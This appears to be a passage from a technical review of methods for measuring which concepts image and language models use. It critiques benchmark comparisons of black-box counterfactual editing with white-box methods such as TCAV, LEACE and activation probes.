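In 2019, Goyal and colleagues trained their generator on images with concept labels. By 2023, Gat and colleagues could get useful edits from ChatGPT with three examples or none, and *OCCAM* uses no concept labels. The analyst may now contribute only a word. The meaning of that word depends on models that other people trained, including, for instance, whether "beard" covers stubble.

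*UNBOX* relies on such models even more heavily, since it doesn't start from real images. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the target network returns its probability for a chosen class. Two language-model agents then revise the description according to whether the probability rose or fell. If the generator tends to add snow when it draws a husky, the effect of the snow may be mistaken for the effect of the dog.

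Mistakes by the outside models become part of the result. Suppose half the beards in a set of portraits are thick, with an effect of 0.3, and half are stubble, with an effect of 0.05. The true average is 0.175. If the segmentation model finds 95 percent of the thick beards but only 40 percent of the stubble, and the analyst discards the portraits where it finds nothing, the average becomes

(0.95 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 0.23.

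Every edit in this example is perfect, so the error comes entirely from which portraits were kept. The analyst should therefore also look at the discarded ones.

Language models make mistakes that are harder to notice. For a second benchmark, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a teenager's tweet as if a farmer had written it. The new version mentions the fields, as intended, but it also opens with "Gosh" instead of "OMG". A classifier that responds to the change may be responding to the writer's apparent age. GPT-4 also wrote the reference edits, so any habit it shares with ChatGPT, whose edits were being tested, would make ChatGPT's edits look better than they are.

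Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o, which was also one of the three models under test, sometimes made errors. If it omits a concept when listing those in a question, that concept is not tested.

The labelling work therefore shifts from making examples to checking edits. Gat and colleagues trained small models to recognise each concept in a review and discarded edits in which another concept had changed. They used this filter only to prepare training data for their matching method, but it would suit any set of edits. An analyst should also inspect a random sample by hand. If none of 100 sampled edits is faulty, the share of faulty edits in the whole set is probably below about 3 percent. Repeating the analysis with a different outside model also helps, although both models may make the same mistake.

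### Concepts that cannot be masked

Some concepts can't be removed by deleting part of the image. Age and lighting affect a whole portrait, and "bald" describes an absence of hair. A smile has a location, but covering the mouth doesn't produce an unsmiling face, and it also hides any lipstick. For these concepts the analyst has to replace one value with another, for instance with a generator like those of Goyal and colleagues, or find matching images.

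Running concept detectors on the original and edited inputs tests whether the edit worked. Only the output of the detector for the chosen concept should change. If an edit is meant to remove smiles but a detector still finds one in 30 percent of the edited faces, and the network gives those faces their original scores, the average difference in score is only 70 percent of the true effect. The detectors must not come from the editing tool, since an edit can match a generator's internal representation of a smile without producing a smile in the image.

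To change a concept like gender, the analyst also has to decide which related features should change with it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the ideal test of whether a "doctor" classifier uses gender would replace every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. This test keeps clothing and posture fixed but doesn't specify whether hair length should change. The analyst has to make such choices before editing and report them with the result.

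### Edits that look unnatural

A classifier may react to signs of editing rather than to the missing concept. *OCCAM* addresses this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of their activations in a standard network and is zero when those statistics agree. The distance between original and edited images was 0.76 for Broden and 1.20 for ImageNet-S, and the paper concludes that the drops in confidence come from the missing regions rather than from the editing. But the distance describes each set as a whole, so a faint seam around each deleted object might hardly change it and still influence the classifier.

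A more direct control is to repaint an irrelevant patch of the same size elsewhere in the portrait and record the change in the score. If removing the beard lowers the score by 0.20 and repainting a patch of wall lowers it by 0.05, up to a quarter of the beard's apparent effect may come from the repainting itself.

For a generator, the equivalent is to rebuild the image without changing the concept. Any difference between the classifier's scores for the original and the rebuilt image is due to the generator, and would also affect a comparison between a real image and a generated one. That may be why comparing real images with generated ones did worse than comparing pairs of generated images on the bars and the rooms. With text, the analyst can have the language model rephrase a passage without changing its content and see whether the answer changes.

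### Sampling noise

An image classifier usually returns the same score for the same image, so the noise comes from the choice of images. If the differences for individual portraits have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 100 portraits has a standard error of 0.03.

A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. If two answers are about equally likely and the analyst samples 50 answers per version, the difference between versions in the share of either answer has a standard error of 10 percentage points. When a measure can't be negative, as with divergence, noise can only push it up from zero. With three fairly common answers and 50 samples per version, the divergence between two identical versions averages about 0.04. The analyst can measure this baseline by sending the unedited question in two batches and comparing the answers.

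More samples reduce the noise but cost money. Matton and colleagues instead fit one statistical model to all the questions in a dataset and assume that related concepts, such as different aspects of social identity, have effects of similar size. This makes estimates from 50 answers more stable, but it may also make an unusual concept's effect seem closer to the effects of other concepts in its category than it is. A surprising result for one question is therefore worth checking with extra samples.

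### Interfaces that return only labels

If the interface returns only "male" or "not male", the analyst should count the label changes in each direction separately. Suppose removing the beard changes 17 labels in 200 pairs, 14 from "male" to "not male" and 3 the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 percent of the time, so the edit has probably lowered the scores for "male". If the same edit had changed 9 labels one way and 8 the other, its effect would be hard to distinguish from noise.

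The analyst can detect effects that change no labels by gradually blending each portrait with one that the classifier labels "not male" and finding the point where the label changes. If the label changes only once along the way, a binary search locates this point to within a thousandth of the full blend in ten queries. If the bearded version keeps the label "male" until the blend is 60 percent of the way to the other portrait, and the clean-shaven version only until 45 percent, the beard was contributing to that label. Blended faces aren't natural portraits, so the analyst should repeat the test with several other "not male" portraits and check that the beard shifts the point in the same direction each time.

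## Experiments that compare white-box and black-box methods

Only a few experiments have run white-box and black-box methods on the same networks and concepts. To score the methods, researchers need a reference answer to treat as correct, and a reference suited to one question can lead to a low score for a method designed to answer another. When *OCCAM* outperformed *CE-FAM*, for example, the measure gave a higher score to whichever method deleted more of the evidence.

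### Hide and Seek and TCAV on photographs

Tokas and colleagues compared their black-box method, Hide and Seek, with TCAV and with post-hoc concept bottleneck models used as students. Hide and Seek starts from the name of a concept, such as "smiling", and a collection of unlabelled images. SigLIP turns the name into a vector. Because SigLIP places texts and images in different regions of its latent space, the method subtracts the average vector of many unrelated words. It also makes the vectors of all the concepts under study perpendicular to one another, which helps separate concepts that SigLIP tends to confuse. A concept's vector therefore depends on which other concepts are studied. The 50 images that best match the final vector serve as examples of smiling.

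The method then has to find the smile in each image. It compares the vector with each patch of the image and selects the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, about 7 percent of them. It hides these patches in seven different ways, including a blur, solid black and random noise, and keeps the version whose SigLIP embedding has moved most directly away from "smiling". The target network scores the original image x and the masked image x′, and the concept's overall score is

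mean of [f(x) − f(x′)] / standard deviation of [f(x) − f(x′)],

taken over the 50 images.

Tokas and colleagues divide a concept's average effect by its standard deviation to lower the scores of concepts with erratic results, but the score then no longer measures the size of the effect. A concept that lowers the probability by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, scores 2. A concept that lowers it by 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.30, scores 1, although its average effect is 15 times as large. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare only the ranking of concepts, but the division changes the ranking too.

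To compute the reference scores, the researchers took 100 images showing each concept, painted the concept's region black, and averaged the drop in the class probability. They used existing outlines for the 26 CelebA concepts. For COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, they used a detection model and a segmentation model to outline 103 concepts, and measured the effect of each on 20 classes. This table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference scores. The student is the version built on SigLIP, which did best overall of the three they tried.

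| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, ViT | CelebA, ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff, ResNet-18 | COCO-Stuff, ViT | COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Concept bottleneck student | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.211 | 0.214 |
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |

Hide and Seek ranks first in every column, but the individual CelebA figures are less precise than they look. An appendix shows that each ResNet-18 figure is the average of two correlations, one per class, each over 26 concepts, although the main text describes the CelebA figures as correlations over 52 pairs of class and concept. For the class "male", Hide and Seek reached 0.528 and TCAV 0.160, but with 26 concepts their 95 percent intervals overlap (about 0.18 to 0.76 and about −0.24 to 0.52).

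The bigger problem is that Hide and Seek and the reference both cover part of a picture and record the drop in probability, so they share errors. If the probability drops whenever a large part of the face is covered, concepts that occupy large regions will rank high in both, whether or not the classifier uses them. Ranking the concepts by area alone would show how much of the correlation comes from this.

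The reference is also a poor match for TCAV because it measures the size of a concept's effect, while TCAV tests whether the network uses the concept. A TCAV result could be entirely correct about use and still correlate weakly with the size of the effect of a black patch. The experiment does support the conclusion that analysts shouldn't use TCAV to estimate the effect of masking a concept.

TCAV had a further disadvantage on COCO-Stuff because its concept examples came from a set of crops based on Broden, while Hide and Seek's came from COCO-Stuff itself. Tokas and colleagues inspected the crops and dropped 27 of the 170 concepts because their labels were wrong. They give the number of remaining concepts as 143 in an appendix but 103 in the main text. On CelebA, all the methods used examples from the same dataset.

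Tokas and colleagues also chose the settings of Hide and Seek that gave the highest correlation with the reference, and they don't describe a similar search for TCAV. The number of example images made little difference on CelebA, but the image-text model mattered a great deal. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP, with the same adjustments to the vectors, lowered the correlation for ResNet-18 on CelebA from 0.615 to 0.237, which is below TCAV's 0.319. Without the adjustments, CLIP reached 0.409. The source of the example images mattered less. The correlation was 0.571 with images from a second collection of faces and 0.463 with images from a third, which was cropped so tightly that hats and necklaces were often out of the frame.

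### A test with a planted shortcut

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that their reference resembles their method, and add a test whose reference doesn't rely on masking. They trained several classifiers, adding a coloured block to a different share of the training images for each, from 0 to 100 percent. The block had a different colour for each class. The more often the block appears, the less the classifier needs real concepts such as smiling, and the worse it does on images without the block. A good method should therefore give the real concepts lower scores on average as the share increases.

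For each classifier, they averaged all concepts' absolute scores and correlated the average with the change in accuracy, so a positive correlation is the correct result. Hide and Seek reached 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations, 0.27 and −0.42, were not statistically significant. The three students' correlations ranged from −0.84 to 0.71 on CelebA and were all negative on COCO-Stuff. The paper's text mentions four shares, but its table has eleven, which fits the reported p-values. The text and table also differ on whether the accuracy measure is accuracy without the block or the gap between accuracy without it and with it.

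This is better evidence than the main experiment, because the reference comes from how the classifiers were trained. But it checks only whether the average score falls, so a method could pass while ranking individual concepts wrongly. The usual TCAV score is also badly suited to the test, because it depends only on the signs of the derivatives and may not fall as the derivatives shrink. A version of TCAV based on the size of the derivatives would be a fairer comparison.

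Hide and Seek takes much less computing time than TCAV when the analyst wants to study many networks. On one graphics card, it took 348.7 seconds to score the CelebA concepts for both classes, and only 10.6 of those seconds depended on the target network. TCAV took 405.8 seconds and has to be rerun in full for each new network. This comparison excludes query fees. A commercial service would charge for the images that Hide and Seek sends to the target, up to 26 × 50 × 2 = 2,600 per class.

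They also ran Hide and Seek on ten captioning models, without a white-box method for comparison. For each model, they listed the 20 objects, out of 79, that did most to make the captions use male words and the 20 that did most to make them use female words. "Tie" was on the male list of nine models, and "cake" was on the female list of seven. If the lists were random, one or two of the 79 objects would still appear on six or more of the male lists, and the same is true of the female lists. The evidence is therefore weak for "bottle", which was on six male lists, and "carrot", which was on six female lists.

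### Restaurant reviews edited by people

People can rewrite a text to change one concept, which gives a reference for that concept's effect without masking. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote them so that the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, became negative or disappeared, while everything else stayed the same. The result was 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99 percent of the edits the majority label matched the intended one.

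Abraham and colleagues trained several language models to predict a review's star rating, from one to five. The reference effect of an edit is the change in the five probabilities between the two versions of the review. Each explanation method sees only the original and has to predict this change. Three of the methods need nothing from inside the target:

- The matching method looks for another review that already has the desired opinions, according to a separate classifier, and compares the target's outputs for the two reviews.
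- The group comparison subtracts the average output for reviews with one opinion from the average for reviews with the other.
- S-Learner is a small student, a logistic regression that predicts the target's output from the four opinions.

The white-box methods in the next table are TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP, and the target is RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT. The error in direction is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes, the error in size compares only their lengths, and the combined error is the distance between them. Lower numbers are better for all three errors.

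| Method | Access | Error in direction | Error in size | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | black-box | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Group comparison | black-box | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| S-Learner | black-box | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| TCAV | white-box | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ConceptSHAP | white-box | 1.06 | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| INLP | white-box | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Random guess | none | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

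Abraham and colleagues conclude that most methods can't beat the simple matching baseline. But the black-box methods had information that the white-box methods lacked. All three were given the change they had to predict, for instance from bad food to good food, and two were also given predicted labels for all four opinions. TCAV and ConceptSHAP were given only the fact that the food had changed.

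This alone could produce TCAV's error of about 1 in direction. Suppose changing bad food to good food shifts the probabilities by e, and the reverse change shifts them by −e. If a method predicts the same shift t for both changes, its errors are 1 − cos(t, e) and 1 + cos(t, e), which average 1 for any t. The concept vector adds to the problem because Abraham and colleagues trained it to separate reviews that mention the food, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. A step along it therefore represents saying more about the food, which has no obvious connection with a higher or lower rating.

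INLP also wasn't given the direction of the change, but it uses the activations of the actual review. Erasing the opinion of the food should lower the rating of a review that praised it and raise the rating of one that complained, so INLP can still predict the correct direction. On RoBERTa and BERT, its error in direction matched that of the best black-box methods. On GPT-2, the error was 1.00, no better than guessing. The result of a comparison on a single network could therefore have depended on which network was chosen.

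The table lacks a useful baseline, a method that always predicts no change. Its combined error and its error in size would both equal the average length of the actual change. These two errors are nearly equal for TCAV (0.85 and 0.83) and for INLP (0.84 and 0.81), which suggests that both methods mostly predicted very small changes. A random guess is easier to beat than a prediction of no change, so a small lead over the random guess means little.

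The reference isn't exact either. In 176 pairs of texts, both texts were edited from the same review with the same goal. In most of these pairs, people's ratings of the two texts differed by at most one star, but one star is as large as many of the effects under study.

### Reports of symptoms with exact references

Toker and colleagues' generated texts avoid this noise because formulas determine every concept in both versions of a text. In one of their three datasets, patients describe up to seven symptoms and the target model classifies the illness as migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Toker and colleagues ran LEACE on the three target models whose activations they could edit. The figures below are averages over those three models, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

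| Method | Access | Error | Order of two changes to one text | Overall order of the symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the same task | black-box | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | black-box | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Rewriting by a language model | black-box | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| LEACE | white-box | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | white-box | | | 0.33 |

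The error is the average of the same three distances as in the restaurant experiment. The next column shows how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes to a text raises a class's probability more. The last column shows how many of the 21 pairs of symptoms the method ranks correctly by importance.

Whether a method is white-box or black-box doesn't explain these results well. Matching and rewriting are both black-box methods. Matching did best, but rewriting was no better than LEACE at ordering changes to a single text and worse at ordering the symptoms overall.

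LEACE may do badly partly because its edit differs from the change in the reference. It moves the average activations of patients with and without a headache to the overall average. If half the patients have a headache, each group's average moves only half the distance to the other's. For a target that responds linearly, the effect estimated with LEACE would then be about half the effect of a headache appearing or disappearing. A fairer test would have edited the activations to match those of patients in the other group.

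The best matching method may succeed partly because its encoder resembles the target model. Its error, averaged over all three datasets, was 0.16 for DeBERTa, which was trained for the same task as the encoder, and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not. If the encoder and the target have learned similar features, texts with similar representations in the encoder also have similar representations in the target. The analyst then gets some of the advantages of white-box access without seeing the target's internals.

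### Probes and models that read only the text

Companies that run language models may want to flag conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect such "high-stakes" conversations from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31 of 80. They compared the probes with language models that read only the conversation. They fine-tuned some of these models on the examples used to train the probes and asked others, without fine-tuning, whether the stakes were high.

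They call the text readers "black-box" methods, although the only one that involves the target model is the target itself, Llama-3.3-70B.

GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The test conversations came from six other datasets, including medical dialogues and messages about mental health, and GPT-4o labelled them by rating the stakes from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations rated 4 to 7 and those whose ratings GPT-4o was unsure about. They checked some of the labels by hand and found them highly consistent with their own. The labels may still favour other language models that judge the stakes by reading the text, because GPT-4o produced them the same way. Removing the borderline cases also makes the task easier for every method.

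Across the six datasets, the best probes ranked high-stakes conversations above others about as reliably as fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the largest text readers did better. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best text reader caught 55 percent. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, both methods would raise about 990 false alarms, while the probe would find 430 real cases and the text reader would find 550.

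The probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation, because Llama had already computed the activations while answering the user. An outside auditor who had to run Llama to get the activations would lose most of this saving. McKenzie and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that the probe scores every conversation and a text reader also assesses those with the least certain scores. For a given amount of computation, this combination did better than either method alone. Training the probes on a few examples like those they would be used on also improved them. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted text reader.

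This comparison is fair for a company that only wants to detect these conversations, but only the probe can show whether Llama encodes the concept. A separate text reader would flag the same conversations if the company replaced Llama with another model, so its accuracy describes the text rather than Llama. The text reader can still serve as a control, much like a classifier trained on raw pixels. If it detects the concept reliably and a probe doesn't, the information is in the conversation but not in the layer in a form the probe can read.

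The probe's success doesn't show that Llama uses the concept either. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one of the main difficulties with probes is that they detect correlations in the activations instead of causal variables.

### Asking the target about its own answer

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes a predictor that does use the target but reads no activations. One thing it predicts is whether the target has answered a question correctly. After the target has given the answer a to the question x, the analyst asks several follow-up questions q_1, …, q_d about its confidence or belief in the answer. For each one, the analyst records the probability that the target would reply "yes",

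z_j = P(yes | x, a, q_j),

and trains a linear classifier on these numbers. The classifier works like a probe, except that its inputs are replies instead of activations. For instance, the target might say "yes" with a probability of 0.9 when asked if it is sure and 0.3 when asked if an expert might disagree, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each reply. The follow-up questions don't depend on one another, so the analyst can send them all at once.

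The method needs access to the probabilities of the most likely next words, which Casper and colleagues would classify as grey-box access. If a service returns only text, the analyst can ask each question repeatedly and count how often each reply occurs.

Comparing this predictor with one trained on the target's activations shows which better predicts mistakes, but it provides less evidence about what the activations encode. If the replies separate right answers from wrong ones, the activations that produce those replies must also differ. However, each follow-up question is a new input, and the target may compute whether its answer was doubtful only after receiving that question. A probe on the activations from before the question could then fail even though the replies are informative.

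A simple control would be to give a different language model the same questions and answers. If its replies predict the target's mistakes just as well, the target's replies may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than anything specific to the target. The same control would work for the predictor trained on activations, which could be trained instead on the second model's activations for the same text.

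### What a fair comparison would need

In each of these experiments, at least one method measures something different from what the reference answer measures. A fair comparison would use networks whose internal mechanism is known, with separate reference answers for whether a concept is encoded, whether the network uses it, and what effect it has.

Small networks show why three references are needed. Let x1 stand for a square jaw and x2 for a beard. The two are independent, and each is +1 or −1. The concept is the beard, and the layer under study has activations a1, a2 and sometimes a3.

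| Activations | Output | Can a linear model read the beard? | Does the output depend on it inside the network? | Does changing the beard in the input change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | a1 | yes | no | no |
| x1, x1 | ½a1 + ½a2 | no | no | no |
| x1, x2 | a1 + a2 | yes | yes | yes |
| x1, x2, x2 | a1 + a2 − a3 | yes | only if an edit changes a2 and a3 by different amounts | no |
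| x1, x1·x2 | a1·a2 | no | yes, but along no single direction | yes |

The first two rows are Networks A and B from earlier. In the fourth row, two copies of the beard cancel out, so editing one copy changes the output, although shaving the man in the picture would not. In the last row, the output is x1·x1·x2 = x2, so the network responds only to the beard, yet no flat boundary in the layer separates bearded from clean-shaven faces. For several of these networks, a correct probe, a correct edit and a correct query would give different answers. A benchmark that used only the last column as its reference would mark the probe wrong in the first row, even though the probe is right about encoding.

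Researchers can still usefully score a white-box method on how well it predicts effects, because an engineer with full access may want to know in advance what users will notice. They should then report that this is what they tested. They could also measure how often each method correctly answers the question it was designed to answer.

Some experiments already have part of this design. Goyal and colleagues knew the true effects of colour in their images of bars, and Ravichander and colleagues knew that tense was useless in their training data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) comes closer, with 90 networks trained on artificial data, 15 for each of six causal scenarios. Of the 100 concepts, 85 have no causal path to the network's input, so their correct importance is zero. A probe may still predict some of these 85 accurately if they correlate with the other 15.

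In that experiment, every method's scores add up to 1, and the error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences from the correct scores. An error of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement. Suppose the correct scores for three concepts are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and a method returns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The error is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. The correct scores are shares of the variance in the activations, so they describe how the activations encode the concepts and don't show whether the output depends on them. The paper also notes that some of the tested methods measure something other than shares of variance, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale.

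The other requirements are easier to meet. Every method should receive the same concept examples and the same information about the change it has to predict. Researchers should tune all the methods on one set of networks and test them on another. The results should include simple baselines, such as always predicting no effect or ranking concepts by the size of their regions. Some of the test data should contain correlated concepts, because many of the methods make errors on them.

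Networks with a known mechanism are usually small or artificial, and a method that works on them may fail on a large network trained on photographs. Researchers can partly check whether a method correctly measures a concept's effect on the output of such a network, because carefully editing the input gives a reference for any network they can query. They have no comparable reference for whether a network encodes or uses a concept unless they already understand the network.
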